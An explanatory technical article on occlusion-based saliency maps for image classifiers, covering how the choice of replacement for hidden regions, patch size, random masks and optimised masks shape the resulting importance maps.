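# Occlusion saliency maps: how the replacement for hidden image regions changes the result

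## How hiding part of an image produces a saliency map

An occlusion saliency map shows which parts of an image a neural network relies on when it classifies that image. To make one, a researcher hides a small region, runs the network again, records how much its score changes, and repeats this across the whole image. The technique dates from 2013 and is simple, except that the researcher must decide what to put in place of each hidden region, because a network cannot receive an image with a hole in it.

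### Scores, logits and probabilities

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one number for each class it knows. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that usually means 1,000 numbers, one for "pomeranian", one for "tennis ball" and so on. The raw numbers are the logits, and they can take any value. A last step called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

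p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Every logit appears in the denominator, so the probability of "dog" can rise simply because the logit of "ball" fell.

A saliency map assigns each region of the image a number for how much it mattered to one of these scores. Each map is specific to one network, one image and one class, so the same photograph has different maps for "dog" and "ball".

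### The sliding patch

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier really locates the object in a photograph or gets by on the surroundings. They had trained an eight-layer convolutional network (a network that scans an image with small learned filters) on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Their test, which reached print in 2014, was to slide a grey square over an image and watch the output. The general procedure goes like this:

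1. Run the network on the untouched image and note the score of the chosen class.
2. Place a square patch in the top left corner and overwrite the pixels under it with a replacement, in this case grey.
3. Run the network on the altered image and note the new score.
4. Subtract the new score from the old one and store the difference for that position.
5. Put the original pixels back, move the patch along by a fixed number of pixels (the stride), and repeat until the patch has crossed the whole image.
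6. Colour each position according to its stored number.

Two formulas cover all of this. The first builds the altered image x′ from the original x:

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ a

Here m is the mask, an array with a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to replace, a is the replacement, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Take a row of four pixels with the values 200, 180, 90 and 60, a mask of 1, 0, 0, 1, and a replacement of 128 throughout. The altered row is 200, 128, 128, 60. The second formula gives the importance of the hidden region, with f standing for the chosen score:

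importance = f(x) − f(x′)

A large positive number means a large drop in the score. When the stride is smaller than the patch, the patches overlap and several of them cover each pixel. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) define a pixel's importance as the mean of the measurements from all the patches that covered it.

Zeiler and Fergus published three example images. The first showed a pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face but left the ball visible, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In the second, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel of a car. The third contained several objects, including human faces, but the class score depended on the dog. In the course notes *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) calls the results very surprising for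 their time, because nobody could be sure beforehand that a "dog" classifier would depend on such a narrow part of the picture. Three images are too few to show how the network behaves in general.

Computing time grows with the number of patch positions, because each one requires a run of the network. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Visualizing the processing in the input*, use a patch of 32 by 32 pixels and a stride of 2. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, those settings give 97 positions in each direction, or 9,409 runs for a single map. A stride of 32 cuts that to 49 runs but produces a much coarser map. Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, used a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next patch position and size, and found that 200 samples were typically enough. Patch size also affects the map itself, because a small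 patch may leave enough of the object in view for the network to recognise it anyway.

### A small example

Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, ball and car, and the image shows a dog and a ball on grass. The patch has four positions, which cover the dog's face, its body, the ball and empty grass. The logits below are invented, and the probabilities are computed from them with softmax.

| Region hidden | Logits (dog, ball, car) | Probability of dog | Importance, by probability | Importance, by logit |
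|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 0 | 0.88 | | |
| Dog's face | 2, 3, 0 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 3 |
| Dog's body | 4.5, 3, 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Ball | 5, 0, 0 | 0.99 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Grass | 5, 3, 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

The face matters most on either measure, and hiding it makes "ball" the most likely class, much as in the pomeranian photograph. Hiding the ball raises the probability of "dog" from 0.88 to 0.99, so the ball gets a negative importance. The logit for "dog" does not change, so the increase comes entirely from a lower logit for "ball".

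So the same four runs give two maps: the ball counts against "dog" in one and is irrelevant in the other. Neither is wrong, but a reader has to know which score the map uses. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, takes f to be the logit.

### Why something has to fill the gap

The first layer of a standard convolutional network multiplies every pixel value by learned weights and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the network requires all of them as input, so a researcher who hides a region has to fill it with other values. No value is reserved for missing pixels, so any replacement is also a colour that a real photograph could contain.

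One way round this would be to train a new network that never sees the hidden region. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) analyses 26 methods that simulate removing part of an input, and several of them retrain in this way. Retraining is rarely practical for image networks. Even the coarse grid of 49 patches would require 49 more rounds of training, and the results would describe 49 new networks instead of the one under study.

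Many researchers use zero to represent missing pixels, but the colour it produces depends on preprocessing, the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted from each pixel the mean value at that position over all the training images. If that mean is 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a black pixel becomes −120, a white one becomes 135, and 0 represents the average colour. Sarpong and Commey note that the average ImageNet image is a uniform grey. Zeros inserted after the subtraction would produce this grey, which probably explains why Covert and colleagues list the replacement in the original occlusion method as "zeros" while Zeiler and Fergus describe a grey square.

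Not every paper means this by zero. If the software writes zeros into the raw image before preprocessing, or if the network takes raw values, the patch is black. In the satellite images that Klotz and colleagues study, a replacement of zero appears as a black rectangle. They add that zero is not a plausible reading for some sensors, because a near-infrared band always records some radiation and zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

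Researchers have tried a good many replacements besides zero:

- A constant colour fills the region with a single value, usually black, white, grey or the dataset mean, and each colour makes some regions look more important than others.
- Noise fills it with random pixel values, a variant that *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) traces to 2014.
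- A blur swaps the region for a smoothed version of itself, which removes the detail and keeps the rough colours.
- A patch from another image brings in real photographic texture with unrelated content.
- An inpainter, a generative model that fills holes in images, paints in something that fits the surroundings.
- Averaging uses many replacements in turn and takes the mean of the resulting scores; the fills may ignore the visible part of the image (marginal replacement) or match it (conditional replacement).

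Several of these produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the network's training data, for which its output is less dependable. An example is a photograph of a dog with a flat grey square where its face should be. Training on ordinary photographs put little or no constraint on the network's response to this one. An input can also be out of distribution when each of its values is normal by itself. Sarpong and Commey give the case of two input features that always have equal values in the data. Changing only one of them gives the network a combination that never occurs there.

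### The case for the method

Despite these complications, occlusion is useful mainly because it requires little access to the model. The researcher only has to be able to submit images and read the scores. Mokuwe and colleagues give the example of third-party tools, whose owners may not reveal the model's parameters.

The main alternatives to occlusion maps are gradient-based maps. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the image, which measures how steeply the score would change with a tiny change in each pixel. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, so this method takes far less computation than thousands of occlusions, but it requires access to the network's internals. The gradient can also mislead, because where the score has levelled off, it is close to zero even for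 a feature whose removal would change the prediction a great deal. Occlusion hides the feature and measures the resulting change in the score directly.

A worse problem with some gradient-based maps is that they barely depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, introduced a test for this: replace a network's learned weights with random ones and draw the map again. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that lets only positive gradients through, hardly changed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes that method as close to an edge detector, because it traces outlines in the photograph whatever the network has learned. Plain gradients did change, so the finding does not apply to all gradient-based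 maps. Sarpong and Commey also mark the "deconvnet" as failing. Zeiler and Fergus introduced this visualisation technique in the same paper as the sliding patch, which they used to check it.

Jessica Rumbelow, an interpretability researcher, drew on this contrast in 2022. She argued that the failures belonged to certain gradient-based methods and that maps made by altering the input do not have the same kind of problem. More broadly, she argued that black-box methods apply to any system that turns inputs into outputs, whereas tools built around current architectures may not work on future ones. She left open how likely that was.

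She seems right on the narrow point, almost by construction, because an occlusion map consists only of differences between the network's own scores, and scrambling the weights changes those scores. That is a fairly low bar, since a map can depend on the network without showing whether a drop in the score came from the missing face or from the grey square. Bau adds that the choice of how to mask is arbitrary and that each map covers a single image, with no guarantee that the network treats the next one the same way.

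### Two effects in one number

The arbitrary masking is the deeper trouble. Write f(x without R) for the score the network would give if region R could simply be absent. The measured importance then splits in two:

f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − f(x without R)] + [f(x without R) − f(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of removing the old content, which is what most people want to know, and the second is the effect of adding the new content. Nobody can measure either one separately, because a standard network can't compute the middle term.

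Klotz and colleagues report a misleading result for a satellite image that their network labelled as agricultural land with a score of 0.90. When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the score rose to 0.99. The covered area therefore has an importance of −0.09, which, read literally, means that the farmland there was evidence against the agricultural label. They attribute the rise to the black replacement, which can push the image out of distribution. This is plausible, though a single image cannot prove it. Competition between classes, as in the dog and ball example, is not an obvious explanation, since this network could assign several labels to one image and such networks usually give each label its own probability. The farmland outside the rectangle explains why the score did not collapse, but not why it rose.

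A more direct comparison keeps the visible pixels fixed and changes only the fill. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method for finding sets of pixels that suffice to preserve a network's response. For a photograph of a spaniel, the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.34 when the chosen pixels were on a grey background and 0.93 when they were on a blurred copy of the photograph. For a coucal, a kind of bird, the probabilities were 0.26 and 1.00. The comparison somewhat favours the blur, because the method had chosen the pixels with a blurred background in place. The blur also kept the rough colours and shapes of the original scene. The grey may have lowered the score and the blur may have raised it, but the two probabilities alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

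## How much of the image to hide at once

Local perturbation hides a small region of the image and leaves the rest in place. A sliding patch of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. Global perturbation hides a large share of the image at once, up to everything except one region. In the example of the spaniel on a grey background, the replacement covered nearly everything except a few chosen pixels. Global perturbation is unrelated to a "global explanation", which describes a whole model rather than its response to one image. Local and global perturbation each give a number for how much a region matters, and the two numbers can contradict each other.

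### Two goldfish and two wheels

Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish, and a network's "goldfish" score is 1 when at least one fish is visible and 0 when neither is. Hiding either fish leaves the score at 1 because the other is still visible, so a patch that covers one fish at a time makes both look irrelevant. But the left fish alone is enough to keep the score at 1 when everything else is hidden.

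Suppose the network recognises a bicycle only when both wheels are visible. Hiding either wheel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each wheel seems to account for the entire score. But showing one wheel alone also gives a score of 0, so the same wheel seems to contribute nothing.

| | Goldfish (either is enough) | Bicycle (the network needs both) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both regions visible | 1 | 1 |
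| Score with one region visible | 1 | 0 |
| Score with neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from hiding one region | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from showing one region alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each region | ½ | ½ |

The last row comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. For an image, it works like this: start with every region hidden, reveal the regions one at a time, and note how much the score rises when region i appears. The Shapley value of region i is the average of that rise over all possible orders. With two fish there are two orders. The left fish adds 1 if it appears first and 0 if it appears second, an average of ½. A wheel adds 0 if it appears first and 1 if it appears second, which is also ½. For n regions the formula is

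φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of regions that leave out i, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible.

Averaging over every combination of hidden regions never overlooks a fish or counts a wheel twice. However, a reader who sees ½ for each of two regions can't tell whether the network needs both or only one, which may matter. With 49 regions, there are 2⁴⁹ combinations, which would take about 563 trillion runs of the network, so in practice researchers estimate the average from a sample of masks.

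### Patch size, and going from coarse to fine

Choosing the size of a sliding patch involves a trade-off between spatial detail and a measurable change in the score. A small patch can separate a dog's eye from its ear, but hiding either may barely change the score. A large patch produces a clear drop but doesn't show which part of the hidden area caused it. A shorter stride adds positions and makes the map look smoother, but the trade-off remains because each measurement still applies to a whole patch.

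The right patch size depends on the size of the important features, which nobody knows in advance. In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) point out that finding the right size may take many trials. Their alternative, hierarchical perturbation, starts with large patches and tests smaller ones only where the large ones had an effect. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, their formula gives 49 overlapping squares of 56 by 56 in the first round. The procedure fills each square with its own average colour and adds any drop in the score to the map. It ignores rises, so the map never shows evidence against the class. It then sets a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values in the map and tests smaller squares only in areas that reach it. The rounds continue until the squares reach a minimum size or no area reaches the threshold.

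The number of runs therefore varies with the image. An image of a small bright object on an empty background needs few runs, because most of the image is excluded early.

The method used by Cooper and colleagues perturbs one place at a time, so it can't detect interactions between separate regions. They give the example of a microwave and an oven, where hiding both at once might change the prediction by more than the sum of the two separate changes. If no single large square covers both objects, the coarse round may identify no regions to follow up.

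### Random masks

Detecting joint effects requires hiding several places at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this with thousands of random masks. In their standard setup, for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the steps are:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 with probability p, the keep-probability, and otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring cells so that the hidden areas have soft edges.
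3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, which dims the hidden areas towards zero, and record the network's score.
5. Repeat with new masks, then average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its score.

As a formula, the importance of pixel u is

S(u) = (1 / (p · N)) · Σ_i f(x ⊙ m_i) · m_i(u)

where N is the number of masks and m_i(u) is the value of mask i at that pixel. If one ignores the soft edges, as Covert and colleagues do, this is the mean score over all the masks that leave the pixel visible.

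Petsiuk and colleagues avoided switching single pixels on and off because scattered pixel changes can shift a network's score for no sensible reason, and because there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. In one of their examples, a network also detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, possibly because black sheep were scarce in the training data. The published settings were p = 0.5 (the probability that each mask cell stays visible), with 8,000 masks for the ResNet50 network and 4,000 for VGG16.

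The keep-probability matters more than it may seem. We add a region of empty water to the goldfish photograph and some bare road to the bicycle photograph, neither of which affects the score. The values of S below assume independent regions and unlimited masks.

| p | Each fish | Water | Each wheel | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

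The water scores 0.75 at p = 0.5 because at least one fish is visible in three quarters of the masks. At p = 0.9 a fish is almost always visible, so the fish and the water get nearly the same score. At p = 0.1 the fish score well above the water, but the wheels rarely appear together, so the gap between wheel and road shrinks to 0.09. At p = 0.5 the gap between object and background is 0.25 in both photographs.

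Sakowicz's 2022 master's thesis, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, reports this leakage of credit on a real network and names it saliency misattribution. The test photograph had a dog in the top cell, a cat at the bottom right and nothing relevant at the bottom left. As p rose to 0.9, the bottom-left cell looked nearly as important as the dog. The cat's cell did not gain credit this way, because showing the cat lowered the probability of "dog". Sakowicz expects misattribution to fade as the number of masks grows, which seems only partly right. More masks average out chance differences in which regions appear together, but the figures in the table are calculated for unlimited masks, and the water still scores 0.75.

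The thesis recommends keeping between 20% and 50% of the image visible. The arithmetic above supports this, though the recommendation is based largely on a parameter search over just two images. The choice of p can change which regions look important. For a bull mastiff in the thesis, the eyes and snout came out as the least important area with a high keep-probability, but not with a low one. Sakowicz attributes this to the eyes and snout also suggesting a pug or a shih-tzu, so they mainly help the competing breeds when the rest of the dog is visible.

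The placement of cell borders can also shift the map's peak. In a photograph of several goldfish, Sakowicz placed a border through the fish with the highest importance, and a different fish then scored highest. A border through that second fish moved the peak back to a piece of the first. RISE reduces this effect by shifting its grid at random. Sakowicz's thesis proposes a variant, VRISE, that replaces the square cells with irregular polygons drawn from many different meshes. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, VRISE did somewhat better than RISE on tests that remove or restore pixels, but slightly worse on a test of whether the map's peak falls on the object.

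### Searching for the smallest region

With random masks, most runs test combinations of hidden regions that reveal little. Another approach is to search for one mask that reveals a lot. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines two targets for this search. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one.

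These definitions separate the cases that the Shapley value scores the same. For the goldfish, one fish is sufficient, and only removing both destroys the classification. For the bicycle, the sufficient region is both wheels, and removing either one destroys the classification. In a photograph of seals, Dabkowski and Gal found that a tiny region containing part of one seal's face and its whiskers was sufficient to keep the network more than 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger and removed all the evidence for seals.

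Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, showed how to find such regions by optimisation. They let each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the values step by step, using the gradient of the score. Their "deletion game" looks for a small region whose removal lowers the score f:

minimise λ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f(x′)

The sum measures how much of the image the mask hides, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for hiding it. The "preservation game" rewards a high score and penalizes every pixel that stays visible.

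In this raw form the search goes wrong, because tiny patterns that no photograph would contain can make a network's score collapse. One of their masks added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly but still destroys the "tabby cat" prediction. Such a mask satisfies the formula but doesn't explain how the network handles ordinary cats.

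Fong and Vedaldi therefore added restrictions. They optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it eight times, which rules out single-pixel specks. They also shifted the image slightly at each step, so that a pattern tuned to exact pixel positions would stop working, and added a charge for differences between neighbouring mask values. The full objective is

minimise λ₁ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · Σ_u |∇m(u)|³ + E[f(x′)]

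where ∇m(u) is the change in the mask around pixel u and E is the average over the random shifts. They used a blur as the replacement in most of their experiments, partly because sharp contrasts against a constant colour or noise make such artefacts easier to produce.

Each map took 300 iterations. For a truck, the final mask covered the upper half of the vehicle. A competing gradient-based method had highlighted the back bumper, but when Fong and Vedaldi hid a box-shaped area over the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. The paper's title refers to "black boxes", but the method requires gradients, so it lacks the main practical advantage of occlusion.

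Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce the mask directly, so that the class stays recognisable from the region inside the mask and becomes unrecognisable once that region is removed. After training on 250,000 images, the network can process more than a hundred images a second, with one forward pass each. When the training used only correct labels, the network learned to ignore the label and always mask the dominant object, so Dabkowski and Gal had to supply a false label 30% of the time. Cooper and colleagues object that such maps are divorced from the model they are supposed to explain. That is a bit strong, since the classifier's scores drive the training, but the finished map is still a prediction about the classifier rather than a measurement of it.

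### Fixing the area

The weight λ is awkward because it trades the size of the mask against the score, two quantities with no common unit. A different λ gives a different mask, and there is no obvious way to say which is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the trade-off by fixing the area beforehand. For a chosen share a of the image, they look for the smooth mask of that size that gives the highest score:

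m_a = argmax f(x′), subject to Σ_u m(u) = a · (number of pixels)

The method enforces the chosen area by sorting all the mask values from lowest to highest and penalising any departure from a list of zeros followed by ones. With ten pixels and a chosen area of a = 0.3, the target is seven zeros and three ones. The method repeats the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, then reports the smallest area whose score reaches that of the untouched image. Each search takes 1,600 iterations, so all six take 9,600.

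Fong and colleagues argue that no smaller mask can do as well, so a single mask describes a whole family of others. This follows from the definition, but in practice gradient descent may not find the best possible mask, and the six areas tested are widely spaced. It is safer to say that the search found no smaller mask that did as well.

Their porcupine image scored higher when all but about 15% of it was blurred than when the whole photograph was sharp. This was the raw class score before softmax, so lower scores for other classes can't explain the increase. Perhaps the blurred region had contained evidence against "porcupine", or the blur itself added evidence for it. The search also looks for the highest score it can find, which makes a result above the original less surprising.

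SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, searches for a small mask that keeps the output close to its original value. It penalizes differences in either direction, so it doesn't reward such overshoot. The replacement is a mixture of a blurred copy of the photograph and a heavily distorted one. The paper compares methods on a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) by keeping the top 10% of pixels from each method's map and estimating the rest from the visible pixels. The correct class's average probability was 74% with SEAMS and 24% with extremal perturbations.

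In a picture of a basket of strawberries, a SEAMS mask tends to cover one or a few of them. The researchers say this is not a defect because one strawberry is enough for the classification, and they are right about what the method measures. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the unmarked strawberries are irrelevant. The chosen pixels also depend heavily on the network. Masks for the same image from two different architectures shared only about 13% of their combined area, compared with roughly 60% for repeated runs on one of the architectures.

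The cost of all these methods varies widely.

| Method | Network runs for one map | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch of 32 pixels | 49 (stride 32) to 9,409 (stride 2) | Scores |
| Exact Shapley value, 49 regions | About 563 trillion | Scores |
| Hierarchical perturbation | Depends on the image | Scores |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 | Scores |
| Optimised mask of Fong and Vedaldi | 300 iterations | Gradients |
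| Trained masking network of Dabkowski and Gal | 1 run of the masking network | Gradients, during training only |
| Extremal perturbations | 1,600 iterations per area | Gradients |
| SEAMS | 600 to 6,000 | Gradients |

An iteration includes at least one forward and one backward pass, so it takes more computation than a plain run. On one graphics card, Cooper and colleagues measured just under a second per map for hierarchical perturbation, about 25 seconds for RISE and 53 for extremal perturbations. More computation does not always improve the result. On a sample of 100 images, the top 10% of pixels chosen by SEAMS kept 80% of the class probability after 600 runs, but only 73% after 6,000. The longer search made the masks sparser and left fewer pixels with a meaningful rank.

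### Why the replacement matters more as more is hidden

A single 32-pixel patch replaces 2% of the network's input, and a RISE mask with p = 0.5 replaces about half. On ten test images with a small vision transformer, SEAMS replaced an average of 98.3%. The average probability of the correct class was then 0.68 with a grey fill and 0.93 with a blur. As with the spaniel, the comparison favours the blur. The choice of fill did not affect every image, and a carousel scored 0.97 with both.

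A control experiment in *What Pixels Are Enough?* shows more clearly how much the fill can contribute. The researchers kept 10% of the pixels and filled the rest by interpolating between them, with some added noise. The average class probability was 59% with pixels that SEAMS had chosen for the small transformer, 52% with pixels scattered at random, and only 14% with a solid block of pixels in the centre. The random pixels were chosen without regard to what matters to the network, but they did well because interpolating from an even scatter rebuilds much of the photograph.

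Even a constant colour can affect the model's prediction. Dabkowski and Gal note that green might suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a model may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon. The misleading shape is the outline of the mask, which stands out only because the surroundings are blank.

The replacement also sets the baseline score for any method that starts from a fully hidden image. The Shapley values of an image's regions add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the fully hidden one. Suppose the full image scores 0.9, an all-grey image 0.05 and a fully blurred copy 0.5. The regions' values then add up to 0.85 if the replacement is grey, but only 0.4 if it is the blur.

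Hiding less of the image makes the result depend less on the replacement, but some dependence remains. The black rectangle in the satellite image covered only part of the farmland, and the score still rose.

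## Black, grey and white boxes, and the lean towards bright or dark regions

The simplest replacement is a box of one colour. A region that already has that colour barely changes when the box covers it, so it looks unimportant even if the network relies on it heavily. A black box therefore tends to make bright regions look more important than dark ones, and a white box tends to do the opposite.

### A black beetle on white ground

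The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + Σ_i w_i x_i

Here x_i is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 for black to 1 for white, w_i is its weight and b is a constant. Hiding a region S swaps x_i for the replacement a_i at every pixel in S and leaves the other terms alone, so

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ_{i in S} w_i (x_i − a_i)

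A pixel adds nothing to this sum if x_i = a_i, however large its weight.

Suppose a photograph shows a black beetle (brightness 0) on white ground (brightness 1). A classifier computes its "beetle" score by subtracting the beetle's average brightness from the ground's, which gives both regions equal weight and produces a score of 1 − 0 = 1.

| Colour of the box | Score with the ground covered | Score with the beetle covered | Importance of the ground | Importance of the beetle |
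|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 |

The black box gives all the credit to the ground, the white box gives it all to the beetle, and the grey box splits it equally. Grey seems fair here only because the beetle and the ground are equally far from grey. If the beetle is mid-grey, the score of the untouched image is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a grey box gives the ground 0.5 and the beetle 0. A black box gives the ground 1 and the beetle −0.5, because darkening the beetle raises the score.

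In a linear model, changing the box from colour a to colour c changes the importance of region S by (a − c) · W, where W is the sum of the weights in S. If W is zero, every flat colour gives the same result. This happens, for example, when a model detects stripes by adding the brightness of every other row and subtracting the rest. The colour of the box therefore matters most where the model responds to overall brightness and least where it responds to a pattern.

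In a colour image, each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and the same reasoning applies to each. A black box over a pure red area changes only the red values. If the model uses the absence of green and blue to recognise a ripe tomato, the saliency map does not reflect that evidence.

Part of this argument also holds for real networks, which are not linear. If the box has exactly the same colours as the region it covers, the altered image is identical to the original, so a deterministic network gives both images the same score and the region gets an importance of zero.

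### What the box adds

A linear model leaves out much of the effect of the box's outline. Convolutional networks often learn simple edge detectors in their first layer, such as a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour on the right. On a row of white pixels (1, 1, 1, 1), this filter gives 0, 0, 0. A black box over the two middle pixels changes the row to 1, 0, 0, 1, and the filter gives −1, 0, 1. If a model simply added these values, the two edges would cancel. Most networks set negative values to zero first, which leaves a total of 1, so the network responds to an edge that was not in the photograph.

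The same black box placed inside the beetle creates no edge. A white box does the reverse, and a mid-grey box creates edges on both, but only half as strong. The edges therefore add to the lean, because a black box disturbs bright regions through both its colour and its edges. Researchers use the term missingness bias when the look of the box systematically shifts a network's predictions. Fading the box towards its border removes the sharp edge but not the colour in the middle.

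The colour can also count as evidence for a class, as the black rectangle in the satellite image may have done. When Klotz and colleagues blackened most of that image, the network still gave "agricultural land" a score of 0.38. They attribute this to the replacement too, although the pixels still visible could explain part of the score.

A neutral colour, one that carries no evidence for or against any class, would avoid this problem, but there is no reason to expect a network to have one. An elephant, a road and an overcast sky can all be mid-grey, so a network trained on photographs of them may treat a grey box as a weak sign of any of the three.

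### The same gap in integrated gradients

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied this problem in integrated gradients, a gradient-based method from 2017. The method starts from a replacement image a, usually all black, and moves in small steps towards the real image x. At each step it measures how steeply the score changes with each pixel. The importance of pixel i is

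φ_i = (x_i − a_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (a + α(x − a)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the replacement to 1 at the real image. The first factor is the same difference as in the linear formula for occlusion. If a pixel already has the replacement's colour, this factor is zero, and the pixel gets no importance whatever the integral is.

In one example, the network Inception V4 correctly classified a photograph of a killer whale. With a black replacement, the map did not highlight the black parts of the whale. With a replacement of another colour, the map instead misses the parts of the image that have that colour.

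The finding is about integrated gradients, but it also applies to occlusion. In a linear model, the slope for pixel i is w_i at every step, so the integral is w_i and the two methods give the same number for a single pixel. In a real network the numbers differ, but both methods give zero to anything that matches the replacement.

A black baseline is somewhat less of a problem for occlusion with large patches than for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients scores each pixel separately, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets zero. Occlusion gives one score to everything under a patch. If the patch covers black skin and a white eye spot, the black pixels get the same score as the white ones. This makes the problem less visible but doesn't fix it, because the black pixels still contribute nothing to the score.

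The inventors of integrated gradients knew about the effect and regarded it as part of what a baseline means. If black stands for "missing", then black pixels should get no importance. Sturmfels and colleagues answer with a medical example in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a blood sugar level of 0. If the replacement value is also 0, blood sugar gets no importance, even though such a level would be fatal. The inventors' defence works only if the model treats the chosen value as missing, and training on ordinary photographs doesn't teach an image classifier to treat black that way.

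### The number zero has no fixed colour

A replacement also depends on how the software turns colours into numbers. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1. The network had three layers of 1,024 units and reached 98.3% accuracy.

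They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel value, so that black became −1 and white became 0. To compensate, they adjusted the constant term b of each unit in the first layer:

b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

where w holds the unit's weights and m is the shift, here −1 at every pixel. The shift and the adjustment cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should therefore also give them the same maps, a requirement they call input invariance.

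Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values failed, because the shift changes those values directly. Integrated gradients failed when the replacement was zero and passed when it was the smallest pixel value in the data, which is black in both versions.

Kindermans and colleagues did not test occlusion, but the effect on occlusion maps follows from how their two networks are related. The second network satisfies f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) for every image, including images with a box in them. If the researcher shifts the replacement along with the image, the occlusion maps are identical. If the replacement is zero in both cases, the first network gets a black box and the second gets a white one. Covering the black background then does not change the first network's output, and covering a fully white pen stroke does not change the second's. The two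 maps differ for the same reason as the two beetle maps, even though the researcher did not choose a different colour here.

A second version of the test added a picture of checkered boxes to every digit, so the shift varied from pixel to pixel. One flat pixel value no longer corresponded to one flat colour, and even the black replacement failed, with checkered boxes appearing in the map. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference from the statistics of the data, was unaffected.

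The cat is a deliberate attack, but shifts that vary across the image also occur in ordinary use. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted a separate mean at each pixel position, so a box of zeros in their network's input is a piece of the average training image. It is therefore better to choose a colour or picture as the replacement and then preprocess it along with the photograph. Passing the test is still only weak evidence that a method is reliable, because guided backpropagation passes even though scrambling the network's weights hardly changes its maps.

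### What common software uses

Several popular libraries fill the box with zeros. Zero is the default in Captum, a PyTorch library, and in Xplique, from the research group DEEL, but users can change it. Huawei's MindSpore has the zero written into its occlusion code, with no setting to change it.

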